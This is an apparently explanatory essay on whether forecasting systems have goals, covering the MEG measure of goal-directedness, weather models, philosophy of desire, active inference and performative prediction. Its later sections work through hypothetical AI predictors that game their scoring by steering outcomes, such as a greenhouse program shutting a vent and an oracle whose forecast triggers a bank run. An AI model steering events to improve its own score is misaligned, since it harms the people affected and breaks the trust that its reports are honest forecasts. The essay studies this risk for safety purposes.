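Training can still reward a forecast for its effects inside the program. In the last stages of training FGN, Alet and colleagues ran the model for up to eight steps, feeding each output into the next step, and adjusted it to reduce the average penalty over all the steps. The first six-hour forecast was therefore also trained to make later forecasts more accurate, which could in principle make it slightly less accurate itself. But the later forecasts were scored against recorded weather, which was the same whatever the model predicted first. So the model could learn to give itself better inputs, but it could not lower its penalty by making the weather easier to predict.

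### Measuring what a forecaster is directed at

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used Dennett's intentional stance to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate it for a single choice, one imagines a pursuer of that utility function who may be more or less competent. In situation s, the imagined pursuer picks option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d in s). When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the pursuer picks the better option more and more reliably. For each level of success, this is the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. (That is the "maximum entropy"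 in the name.) One then finds the β that best predicts what the real system does and compares the result with a blind guess among the n options:

MEG = max over β of E[ln(probability the pursuer gives to the actual choice)] − ln(1/n).

The average E is over the system's actual behaviour. For a series of choices, the definition adds up the gains in prediction.

The paper's example is another mouse, this time on a floor that is not slippery. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It heads toward the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting pursuer has β = ln 2 and also heads toward the cheese 80% of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always heads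 toward the cheese, the pursuer predicts it perfectly, the average log probability is 0, and the MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system's MEG is zero for any utility function it cannot affect (Proposition 3.3). If the system's actions make no difference to the utility, every way of choosing them achieves the same amount of it. The most random way is to choose each action with equal probability, so assuming that the system pursues that utility does not help predict what it will do.

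MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure, MEG, on a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square while wind pushed it toward a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to two or more, since doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal. They ran these small experiments on a laptop, and they say the calculation may be intractable for large systems.

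They give no example of a forecaster, but the calculation is short. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster receives a "wet" or "dry" signal that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. The forecaster must output "rain" or "dry", and it always follows the signal. For any utility function over the weather, such as +1 for a dry day and −1 for a wet one, the MEG is 0 by Proposition 3.3, because the output does not affect the weather.

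If the utility is +1 for being right and −1 for being wrong, repeating the signal has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and contradicting it has −0.6. As β increases, the imagined pursuer comes closer to always repeating the signal, as the forecaster does. The average log probability therefore approaches 0, and the MEG is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the maximum, even though the forecaster is right only 80% of the time. The mouse that succeeded 80% of the time got 0.19 because it sometimes chose badly, whereas the forecaster always makes the best choice its information allows and errs only when the signal is wrong.

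The same calculation for other rules gives the following results.

| What the forecaster outputs | MEG towards any utility over the weather | MEG towards being right |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | 0 | 0.69 |
| The signal on 80% of days, chosen at random, and its opposite on the rest | 0 | 0.19 |
| "Rain" every day | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the signal | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row looks odd because MEG gives the maximum score to a system that reliably does as badly as possible. It does so because failing that consistently doesn't happen by chance either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

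The maximum MEG depends on how many answers are available. If the forecaster had to choose a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and always chose the one with the lowest expected Brier penalty, its MEG towards a low penalty would be ln 101, or about 4.6. That is about seven times the maximum for a forecaster with two words, but it does not make the forecaster seven times more purposeful. Having more possible answers gives more opportunity to see that the outputs are not random.

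### Does the forecaster aim at accuracy?

The 0.69 can be read as evidence that the forecaster's goal is to be right. We can predict everything it does by supposing that it aims to be right, and for Dennett, being predictable in this way is all it takes to have a goal. The result is not trivial, since a forecaster that outputs "rain" every day scores 0 on the same measure.

On the other reading, training fitted a function to past data, and "aims at accuracy" describes how good the fit is. Any fixed rule maximises some utility function if the utility can depend on the system's own output. The forecaster that outputs "rain" every day scores 0.69 towards a utility that rewards the word "rain". MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, so they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very insightful. Accuracy is a less contrived target, but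 it still depends partly on the output.

MEG can also give a positive score for a goal that nobody would attribute to the system. Suppose an honest forecaster in a dry town outputs "rain" on one day in five, and umbrella sales depend only on the forecast. Proposition 3.3 does not apply, because the forecast affects sales. A pursuer of low umbrella sales with β = ln 2 would also output "rain" on one day in five, so it predicts the forecaster better than a blind guess does. The forecaster's MEG towards low umbrella sales is therefore 0.19, the same as the mouse's towards cheese, even though it rarely outputs "rain" only because the town is dry. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goals, and in this case the evidence is weak and misleading.

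They suggest that changing a system's circumstances might help to separate true goals from spurious ones. ECMWF made such a change in 2026, though not to test for goals, as it prepared to upgrade the physics-based system that supplies the model's starting snapshots. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the old version of the model started from the new snapshots, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The frozen network kept applying the same function to inputs that differed from those it had trained on. ECMWF's staff noticed the problem and retrained the model on some of the new snapshots. If anything was aiming at accuracy here, it was the staff and their training procedure, much as the thermostat adapts only together with its designers.

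This does not quite settle the matter, because a human forecaster with a faulty thermometer would also make worse forecasts while still caring about the truth. But a human can check a forecast against the next day's weather, and AIFS ENS receives no record of how its earlier forecasts turned out, so "fitted function" seems the better description. The choice of description matters little here because of what the model can change. Accuracy is a match between a forecast and the weather, and in principle one could improve it by changing either. A weather model can change only the forecast, so even if accuracy were its goal in the fullest sense, the goal would give it no reason to interfere with anything it predicts.

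### Forecasts that lean toward rain

So far the forecaster has treated rain and dry weather alike. Now take the double-weighted forecaster again, whose developers may think that people mind an unexpected soaking more than an unnecessary umbrella. With errors on rainy days counting double, its expected logarithmic penalty is

−2q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

An honest forecaster would face the same trade-off if every rainy day appeared twice in the record, so the weighting doubles the forecast odds of rain. A true chance of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Doubling them gives 6 to 7, so the best report is 6/13, or about 46%. Anyone who knows about the weighting can undo it, since the true chance is r/(2 − r), where r is the reported chance. The forecast still contains all the information, but a reader who takes the reported chance as the true one will be misled.

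If the forecaster has to answer in one word, the double weight makes it output "rain" whenever the chance of rain is above one third. The skating club cancels its party at the same threshold, because a rained-out party is twice as bad for it as a needless cancellation. The club could therefore follow the forecast without doing its own calculation. A user with other stakes, such as a farmer hoping for rain, would get an answer designed for someone with the club's stakes.

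Developers often give variables different weights without this effect. Alet and colleagues, for instance, halved the weight on one atmospheric variable to stop their model from fitting the training data too closely. That weight applies whatever the weather turns out to be, so it doesn't change the best report for any variable, as a weight that depended on whether it rained would. It affects only which errors training reduces most in a network of limited size.

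Fornasiere and colleagues count the double weight as a preference because they think a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that training on the plain logarithmic penalty is just "a natural consequence of making observations". The sum of the logarithms measures how probable the model made the whole record, and swapping the labels "rain" and "dry" throughout would change that sum only if one outcome had double weight.

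The symmetry is real, but breaking it does not seem to amount to a preference about the environment. The double-weighted forecaster favours false alarms over missed rain, but it does not favour wet days over dry ones, and its MEG towards any utility over the weather is still 0. The developers clearly have a preference, since somebody had to choose the weight of two, and the forecaster has a fixed bias that reflects their choice.

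Forecasts can tilt in one direction without reflecting anyone's preference. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts from The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, with hourly records of rain and snow at 42 places in the United States. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained or snowed only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average forecast was 23.2% and the actual frequency was 18.0%, with a wider gap in the warm half of the year. Meteorologists call this tendency to overpredict rain and snow a wet bias.

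Bickel and Kim suggest that the broadcaster's exaggeration was a side effect of how its forecasters edited forecasts, rather than a deliberate response to viewers complaining more about surprise rain than about surprise sunshine. The forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the program seems to have treated all of them as nearly equivalent.

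The figures also fit badly with a simple preference for false alarms. Turning a true 5.5% into a report of 20% would take a weight of about 4.3 on rainy days. With that weight, rain would follow a forecast of 60% only about 26% of the time. But Bickel and Kim found that short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, meaning that it rained about as often as forecast. A more complicated preference could still be involved, but the editing program explains why the errors were mostly in the low forecasts.

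The forecasts that people rarely adjusted had different faults. For eight days ahead, the company's computers forecast 60% 4,082 times and 50% only 95 times, a pattern that serves no obvious goal. Those forecasts were also less accurate than giving the average frequency of rain every day. The human forecasters made shorter-range forecasts much more accurate, but they also introduced most of the bias at low probabilities.

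A skewed report is therefore not enough to show agency. Better evidence would be a skew that changes with what the report can achieve, as it did for the forecaster that won its town a radar. If a broadcaster raised its rain forecasts only in cities where it was losing viewers, that would also be good evidence of agency, but the agent would be the company, using the forecast as a tool.

### Why the case is easy

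AIFS ENS's forecasts cannot change the weather, except in rare cases (a forecast might persuade a city to seed the clouds, for instance). Apart from those cases, the model is guaranteed to score 0 towards every utility over the weather. The guarantee does not cover other things that forecasts influence, such as flights, umbrella sales and public budgets. The forecaster with the radar, for example, steered the council's spending without changing the weather.

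Version 2 of AIFS ENS could not have learned from the effects of its own forecasts, because its training records end in 2024, before anyone was reading those forecasts. This protection would hold even for a predictor whose answers do affect what they describe, as long as its developers trained it only on records from before it was in use. Retraining on recent data weakens the protection. ECMWF (2026) tentatively scheduled a third version for the last quarter of the year, and at some point the training records will include months when people were already acting on the model's forecasts. This makes no difference for rain, which forecasts cannot change, but a traffic predictor retrained in the same way would be learning from traffic that its own earlier forecasts had altered by causing or preventing jams.

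The questions are also very narrow. AIFS ENS produces the same list of physical quantities for every point on the grid. Its inputs do not include who will read the forecast or whether the council has money to spend, so it cannot adjust its answers to either. Its output cannot include promises, threats or advice. An airport manager deciding whether to close the runway has to work from the wind speeds.

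## Beings that only believe, and bodies that act by predicting

A weather model has no desires about the weather and cannot change it. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, who cannot change the weather either but care about it a great deal. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground across a planet, with sensations, beliefs and desires. A Watcher might hope all morning for sun and be disappointed when it rains. But Strawson describes the Watchers as "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" (quoted in the philosophy blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018), and they have no disposition to behave in any way.

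Strawson aimed the story at the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango, for instance, would buy one if the shop were close enough. If the Watchers really want sun, the theory is wrong. Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure instead.

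### Wanting without acting

Döring and Eker (2017), whose reply the blog post discusses, deny that the Watchers want anything. They hold that a person can want something only if there is at least one kind of action they have not ruled out as a way of getting it. They also conclude that nobody can want what they believe they already have, since there would be nothing left to do. The post's objection is that a desire would then vanish whenever its object arrived and reappear whenever it was lost. It seems more natural to say that the desire was there all along, just as a magnetic field remains when someone breaks the compass.

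One could also reply that the Watchers are disposed to act, because they would act if they had limbs. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into an opera-goer.

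That seems right about the word "disposition", but the condition Strawson excludes is the one that matters for safety. If someone gave a Watcher control of a fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft, it would have both a wish for sun and a way to affect the clouds, whatever we had said about its dispositions beforehand. An AI system with preferences but no means of acting on them would be like the Watcher before it got the aircraft, until someone connected the system to the internet.

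Behavioural tests cannot reveal this in advance. A Watcher's MEG, the measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, is 0 towards any utility over the weather, as is the rain model's. We can therefore infer from the rain model's zero only that it cannot affect the weather. Our reason to think it would not try if it could is how people built and trained it.

In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley extends the thought experiment to the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Roughley thinks this is the core of wanting, an attitude expressible as "Let it be the case that the sun shines". For example, a cleaner can want to empty an office bin without looking forward to it or suffering at the thought of a full one.

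If Roughley is right, a machine could have preferences without feeling anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that Strawson thinks desire necessarily involves experience, while Michael Smith and Robert Stalnaker do not. Anyone who sides with Strawson can say that an unfeeling chess engine wants nothing, but this offers its opponent little reassurance, because the engine will still capture their queen.

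### Believing without wanting

The opposite of a Watcher is a being with beliefs but no desires. Eriksson and Hájek (2007) imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still finds some things more likely than others. The monk is a problem for Frank Ramsey's view that the strength of a belief is, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that philosophers now often dismiss such views without serious consideration, partly because of cases like the monk's.

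*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Stalnaker's definition of belief, on which a person who believes that it will rain is someone inclined to do whatever would get them what they want if it did rain. The monk has no desires, so the definition cannot distinguish a monk who expects rain from one who expects a dry day. Either the monk has no beliefs or the definition is incomplete.

On this view, the rain model's 0.05 would become a belief only in combination with someone who acts on it, such as the skating club. List uses simpler definitions. Beliefs represent what things are like, while desires represent a target state or rank several possible states. A system could then have the first without the second. This fits forecasts better, since the club and the umbrella seller can use the same 0.05 for different ends. The result LawZero hopes for is close to the monk, a system that is "cognitively rich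 but conatively bankrupt", to borrow a phrase of Keith Frankish's that *Desire homuncularism* applies to language models. ("Conative" means having to do with wanting.)

Roughley thinks that believing arguably does not depend on wanting, but that wanting depends on believing, because nobody can want something to be the case without a conception of things being the case. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, presented in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), supports the second claim. It shows that if an agent chooses well under many different changes to its environment, and we know its goal, we can work out an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the world from its choices alone. So an agent that keeps succeeding when circumstances change must have information about how the world works. The theorem gives no reason to think that a system with such information must have a goal.

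### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to match the world, and desires are supposed to get the world to match them. The idea goes back to a 1957 example from Elizabeth Anscombe, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list.

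The two lists could match word for word. One is an instruction and the other a record because a mismatch is handled differently for each, so reading a system's output is not enough to tell whether it is a prediction or a plan.

Smith, who defended the idea in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), later described the difference in terms of causes and effects. A belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to satisfy it.

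Sobel and Copp find exceptions for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. We could say that the perception counts only if the driver believes it, but then the definition of belief would be circular. The exception for desire is a fair-weather fan, whose desire for the San Francisco 49ers to win may disappear as soon as the team starts losing.

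These are good objections to Smith's account as a definition, but as a rough test it still gives a clear answer for ECMWF's weather model. If Monday's run puts a storm over Montreal on Friday and Tuesday's snapshots show the storm turning north, Tuesday's run no longer puts it there. Nothing in the program preserves the old forecast or acts to send the storm to Montreal.

### How a prediction can move an arm

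Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, makes the distinction harder to draw. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and both perception and movement serve to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts the sensations you would have if your hand were already there, and your reflexes move your arm until you have those sensations.

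Suppose the cup is 30 cm in front of your hand. Let *p* be the predicted position of the hand, *s* the position that your muscles and joints report, and *b* the position your brain currently believes. A simple version of the total error is

(*s* − *b*)² + (*b* − *p*)².

If *p* stays at 30, the error can fall in alternating steps.

| Step | Reported position *s* | Believed position *b* | Total error |
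|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 900 |
| The belief changes | 0 | 15 | 450 |
| The arm moves | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| The belief changes | 15 | 22.5 | 112.5 |
| The arm moves | 22.5 | 22.5 | 56.25 |

This continues until the hand reaches the cup and the error is zero. If someone holds your arm down, only the belief can change, and the error cannot fall below 450. In the full theory, the two processes run together and each term is weighted by its reliability.

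But if *p* can change too, your brain can more easily remove the error by setting both *p* and *b* to 0, leaving your hand where it was. The arm moves only because the evidence does not revise *p*. By Smith's test, *p* is a desire, because it persists despite contrary perceptions and disposes the body to make it true. Levine describes a goal in this framework as "a prediction the agent works to make true".

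### The dark room

If organisms act to avoid surprise, one might expect them to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "Dark-Room Problem" in a 2012 paper. The usual reply is that an animal predicts that it will have food and warmth, so an empty room would soon surprise it.

Levine's formulas show how the reply works. In them, the surprise of an observation is −ln(probability), the same penalty that forecasters receive in training. Suppose a street is equally likely to be quiet or noisy, while a room is always dark. A creature that forecasts both accurately has an expected surprise of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the street and 0 in the room. If it chooses the place with the lower expected surprise, it goes to the room.

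Now suppose the creature measures surprise against a goal distribution, meaning probabilities that represent what it would like to observe. If the goal distribution assigns 0.01 to darkness and 0.495 to each kind of street, the surprise is about 4.6 in the room and 0.70 on the street, so the creature stays outside.

The goal distribution need not be a realistic forecast. A person lost in a desert may be almost certain they won't find water, while their goal distribution gives nearly all its weight to finding some. Levine points out that any bounded utility function over observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, up to a constant. The reply to the dark-room objection therefore relies on adding preferences to the theory and calling them predictions.

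That leaves the question of where those preferences come from. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related concerns, including whether the theory can specify which surroundings an organism will seek out. An animal's preferences presumably come largely from evolution, while a machine's would come from its designers or its training. A developer who says that a system "only predicts" has not shown that it lacks goals, because in this framework a goal is one kind of prediction.

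### Intentions as expectations

J. David Velleman reached a similar view of intention by a different argument. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argues that an intention is an expectation that makes itself true because the person wants it to. People want this partly because they want to know what they are doing. If you are walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly cannot remember why, you will probably stop until you remember. If you expect to walk home but find yourself boarding a bus, you will be similarly puzzled, so your expectation gives you a reason to walk.

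A belief can also make itself true without being an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault. The belief makes the player nervous, which can cause that serve and the double fault. The player never wanted this, so on Velleman's account the belief was not an intention.

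The wish to be right also isn't enough to determine which intention you form. If you would walk home when you expected to walk, and take the bus when you expected to take it, either expectation would be correct. Something else, such as the weather or a wish for exercise, has to determine which one you form.

### When reducing error becomes steering

The arm suggests a roughly correct rule for artificial predictors: minimising error leads to agency only when the error is measured after the system has acted. A simple example shows that the rule is not exact.

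Suppose a program forecasts the noon temperature in a greenhouse and is penalized by the square of its error. With the vent open, the temperature is equally likely to be 15 or 25 degrees. With the vent shut, it is always 30. The table gives the lowest expected penalty for each vent position.

| Arrangement | Vent open | Vent shut | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener sets the vent and the program forecasts | 25 | 0 | Forecasts 20 or 30, depending on the vent |
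| The program sets the vent and then forecasts | 25 | 0 | Shuts the vent |
| The program sets the vent, with its prediction fixed at 20 | 25 | 100 | Opens the vent |

The second arrangement is a greenhouse version of the dark-room problem. Nobody gave the program a preference for heat, but shutting the vent makes the temperature easier to predict. In the third arrangement, the fixed prediction works as a goal, like the predicted position of the hand.

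The timing of the measurement does not explain these differences. In the first arrangement, the developers could score the program every day after someone had moved the vent, and it would still only learn to forecast. Even if the program moved the vent itself by tossing a coin, it would not come to favour either position if the developers used the error to adjust only its forecasts. A program that already had a good model of the greenhouse, however, could work out the penalties in the second row and shut the vent before anyone had measured anything.

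Steering arises when the action a system takes depends on the errors that different actions would lead to, whether through training or planning. Levine's two formulas differ on this point. When the system updates a belief, the observation is already fixed, so no belief can change how surprising it was. When the system chooses a policy, it averages over the observations each policy would bring about, so it can reduce surprise by changing what happens. The action could also be the forecast itself, as with the forecaster that won its town a radar.

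### Active inference as a definition of agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), propose in *Active Inference* that the theory be used to define and measure agency in AI. They require an agent to act on its own beliefs and desires. Its actions must follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to trace them back to those beliefs and desires. The beliefs are the system's updated probabilities for the state of the world, and the desires are its "prior preferences", which correspond to Levine's goal distribution. Both are probabilities, but they keep the two separate, with opposite directions of fit. By this definition, an ordinary rain model is not an agent, because it has no prior preferences to act on.

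Their measure of agency, empowerment, is how much control a system's actions give it over what it observes next. In their example, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions with distinguishable results. A simulated agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cue shows which is which. Once the agent enters either arm, it cannot leave.

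At the start, left and right both have an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue counts as a second, so empowerment is 1 bit. Inside an arm, every action gives the same result, so empowerment is 0. After visiting the cue, the agent knows the result of each of its three actions, and empowerment is log₂ 3 (about 1.585 bits). Wilson and colleagues label these results intermediate, low and high agency.

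The measure captures control much better than it captures desire. The Weather Watchers would score 0 despite their desires, while a program with no preferences but an accurate model of the maze would score 1.585 after visiting the cue. The score also depends on which observations count. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 distinct observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start because each action leads to different observations. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the system has preferences about. A pure predictor has no such preferences, so none of its observations would count.

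Their maze also shows how a system can act without preferring one outcome to another. The simulated agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will help it find the cheese. It visits the cue anyway, because in active inference an action scores higher for expected information as well as for preferred observations, and the cue is expected to provide 1 bit of information while the arms provide none. Levine calls this a second kind of preference, for what the agent learns rather than for what happens in the world.

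If every observation had the same probability in the goal distribution, the agent would no longer prefer cheese, but it would still go to the cue because it would still get credit for information. A predictor that only receives data doesn't choose what to observe. But if its designers let it choose which measurements to take, and score those choices by how much it learns, it will choose actions for their effects even though it does not care whether it finds cheese or a shock.

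## A stock price oracle: forecasts that change the outcome

The greenhouse program could shut a vent to make the temperature easier to predict. An oracle that forecasts share prices can influence them only through its forecasts, and only if enough traders trust it. When it announces that a share will rise, they buy, and the price goes up.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their main example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when police patrol a street because a program predicts crime there, and the patrol deters it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds.

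Economic sociologists noticed the effect earlier. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes their standard example, the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). The formula "made itself true" because traders began to use it.

The usual argument for proper scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 statement of this assumption. A trusted stock oracle violates it because its forecasts affect the price.

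### The bakery and the shipyard

Suppose the oracle announces a probability *r* that a share will be worth more in a week, and let *q* be the true probability once traders have heard the announcement. Unlike the chance of rain, *q* depends on the forecast. A fixed point is an announcement that is still correct after traders react to it, meaning that *q* = *r*.

For a bakery chain, *q* = 3*r*² − 2*r*³, which means traders exaggerate the oracle's forecast. For a shipyard, *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*r*, so traders mostly, but never completely, follow it. For both companies, the expected Brier penalty is still (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

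| Announced chance of a rise | Bakery: true chance | Bakery: penalty | Shipyard: true chance | Shipyard: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The bakery example has three fixed points, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The oracle's announcement would be true at any of them, but the penalties are 0, 0.25 and 0. An oracle that picks its announcement to minimise the penalty will therefore announce either 0 or 1, meaning that the stock is certain not to rise or certain to rise. Both announcements get the same score, although the bakery's shareholders would prefer a rise.

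The shipyard has only one fixed point, 0.5, and it has the highest penalty of any announcement. An announcement of 1 is false, since it makes the true chance 0.9, but its penalty is only 0.10. The first part of the penalty formula, (*r* − *q*)², measures how wrong the announcement is, and the second part, *q*(1 − *q*), measures how uncertain the outcome is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part. By announcing 1 instead of 0.5, the stock oracle adds 0.01 to the first part but takes 0.16 off the second.

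Weaker influence also distorts the forecast, though less. Suppose the true chance for a quarry is *q* = 0.24 + 0.2*r*, where *r* is the announced forecast. The only fixed point is 0.3. Moving the announcement from 0.30 to 0.29 makes it wrong by 0.008, which adds about 0.00006 to the expected squared penalty. But it also makes the outcome slightly more certain, which lowers the penalty by 0.0008. The penalty is lowest when the announcement is about 0.23, even though the true chance is then 0.29.

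Perdomo and colleagues have a name for each kind of answer. A performatively optimal model has the lowest penalty when the effects of using it are included. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that result from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. In one of their examples, forecasting heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes a coin's true chance of heads 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 0.75, which is correct. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, but the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time.

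### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that a case like the shipyard exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence enough to leave a single fixed point. They also show that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. The bakery's extremes are exceptions of that kind.

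They also limit how large the error can be. Under the Brier score, the gap between the announcement and the truth is at most the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from 0.5. In the quarry case, the error equals this limit. The best-scoring announcement is about 0.27 away from 0.5, the influence is 0.2, and the error is 0.053.

A different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the question has only two answers and the oracle's influence has a known upper limit. In practice, such rules have a serious fault: the penalty for a given error varies enormously across the scale, so an AI trained on one might learn to forecast carefully near 2/3 and carelessly near 1/2. Where there are several fixed points, the AI would still have a reason to favour one at the end of the range. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can remove the error,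 and when the influence is small, the smallest error one can guarantee grows in proportion to it.

To estimate the typical size of the errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast in the 948 that their program finished. The average distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones was 0.10. These were toy worlds in which the reaction to the forecast was always linear, so we can infer little about any real market from this figure.

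Their example of a bank run is more alarming once one works out the penalties. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast *r* of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react so that the true chance is

*q* = *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same Brier penalty, 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain has the lowest penalty, 0.054, because it makes the true chance 0.946. The best reassuring forecast has a penalty of about 0.078. An AI that minimised the penalty would therefore cause the run, even though nobody had given it any preference about banks.

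*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when a question has two possible answers. It also introduced a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

### Why old price records do not settle the matter

These results concern an oracle that picks whichever announcement has the lowest penalty, taking into account the announcement's own effects. A trained oracle might not do this. If its developers train it on share prices from before it existed, then, as with the weather model, training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts.

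Several different programs would fit the records. One might forecast what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, another might look for an announcement that will be true once people have heard it, and a third might look for the announcement with the lowest penalty. They all give the same numbers and receive the same penalties on the old records, because no announcement affected those outcomes. The table shows what each program does afterwards with the shipyard, assuming that the chance of a rise would be 0.55 if the oracle announced nothing.

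| What the program computes | Announcement | True chance afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody hears the forecast | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| A forecast that stays true once people hear it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The forecast with the lowest penalty | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.10 |

In the post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on the paper with Oesterheld, introduce the terms "consequence-blind" for an oracle that ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-aware" for one that takes them into account. The program in the top row is consequence-blind, and the one in the bottom row is consequence-aware. The middle row is harder to classify. An oracle's accurate model of the world might include a machine that publishes forecasts, without the oracle recognizing that it is that machine.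 The oracle could then arrive at a fixed point without choosing it for any purpose.

Training may favour an honest oracle because it is the simpler program. Both kinds of oracle must work out the probabilities, but one that minimises the penalty must then also calculate what to announce, and on old records that extra step doesn't lower the penalty. Rubi and Johannes find this plausible, but they also think an oracle blind to every kind of influence is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for one. If a network has learned to search for low penalties, it may keep searching when its own announcement starts to affect the penalty.

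Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the same uncertainty. A company builds a powerful forecasting system, and the people around it gradually realise that its answers change what happens. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they will. An engineer at the company explains that the system's answer is the observation it expects, with no separate step of deciding what to report. The probability of the observation given the answer therefore has to be 1, which doesn't help distinguish a good forecast from a self-fulfilling one.

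Readers of the story disagreed about whether a real system would get into this position. Some argued that a predictor cannot allow for its own answer while working it out, and that ordinary machine learning would treat facts about the predictor like any other facts. Others replied that the predictor does not need to simulate itself in detail, because a rough generalisation could be enough, such as that people tend to do what the machine on the desk predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up by one of the sceptics, accepts that a predictor could make self-fulfilling prophecies just by believing that very accurate predictors exist.

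The disagreement was partly about training. The sceptics were thinking of a system that learns only from a fixed set of records, while their opponents were thinking of one that keeps learning after people start to use it.

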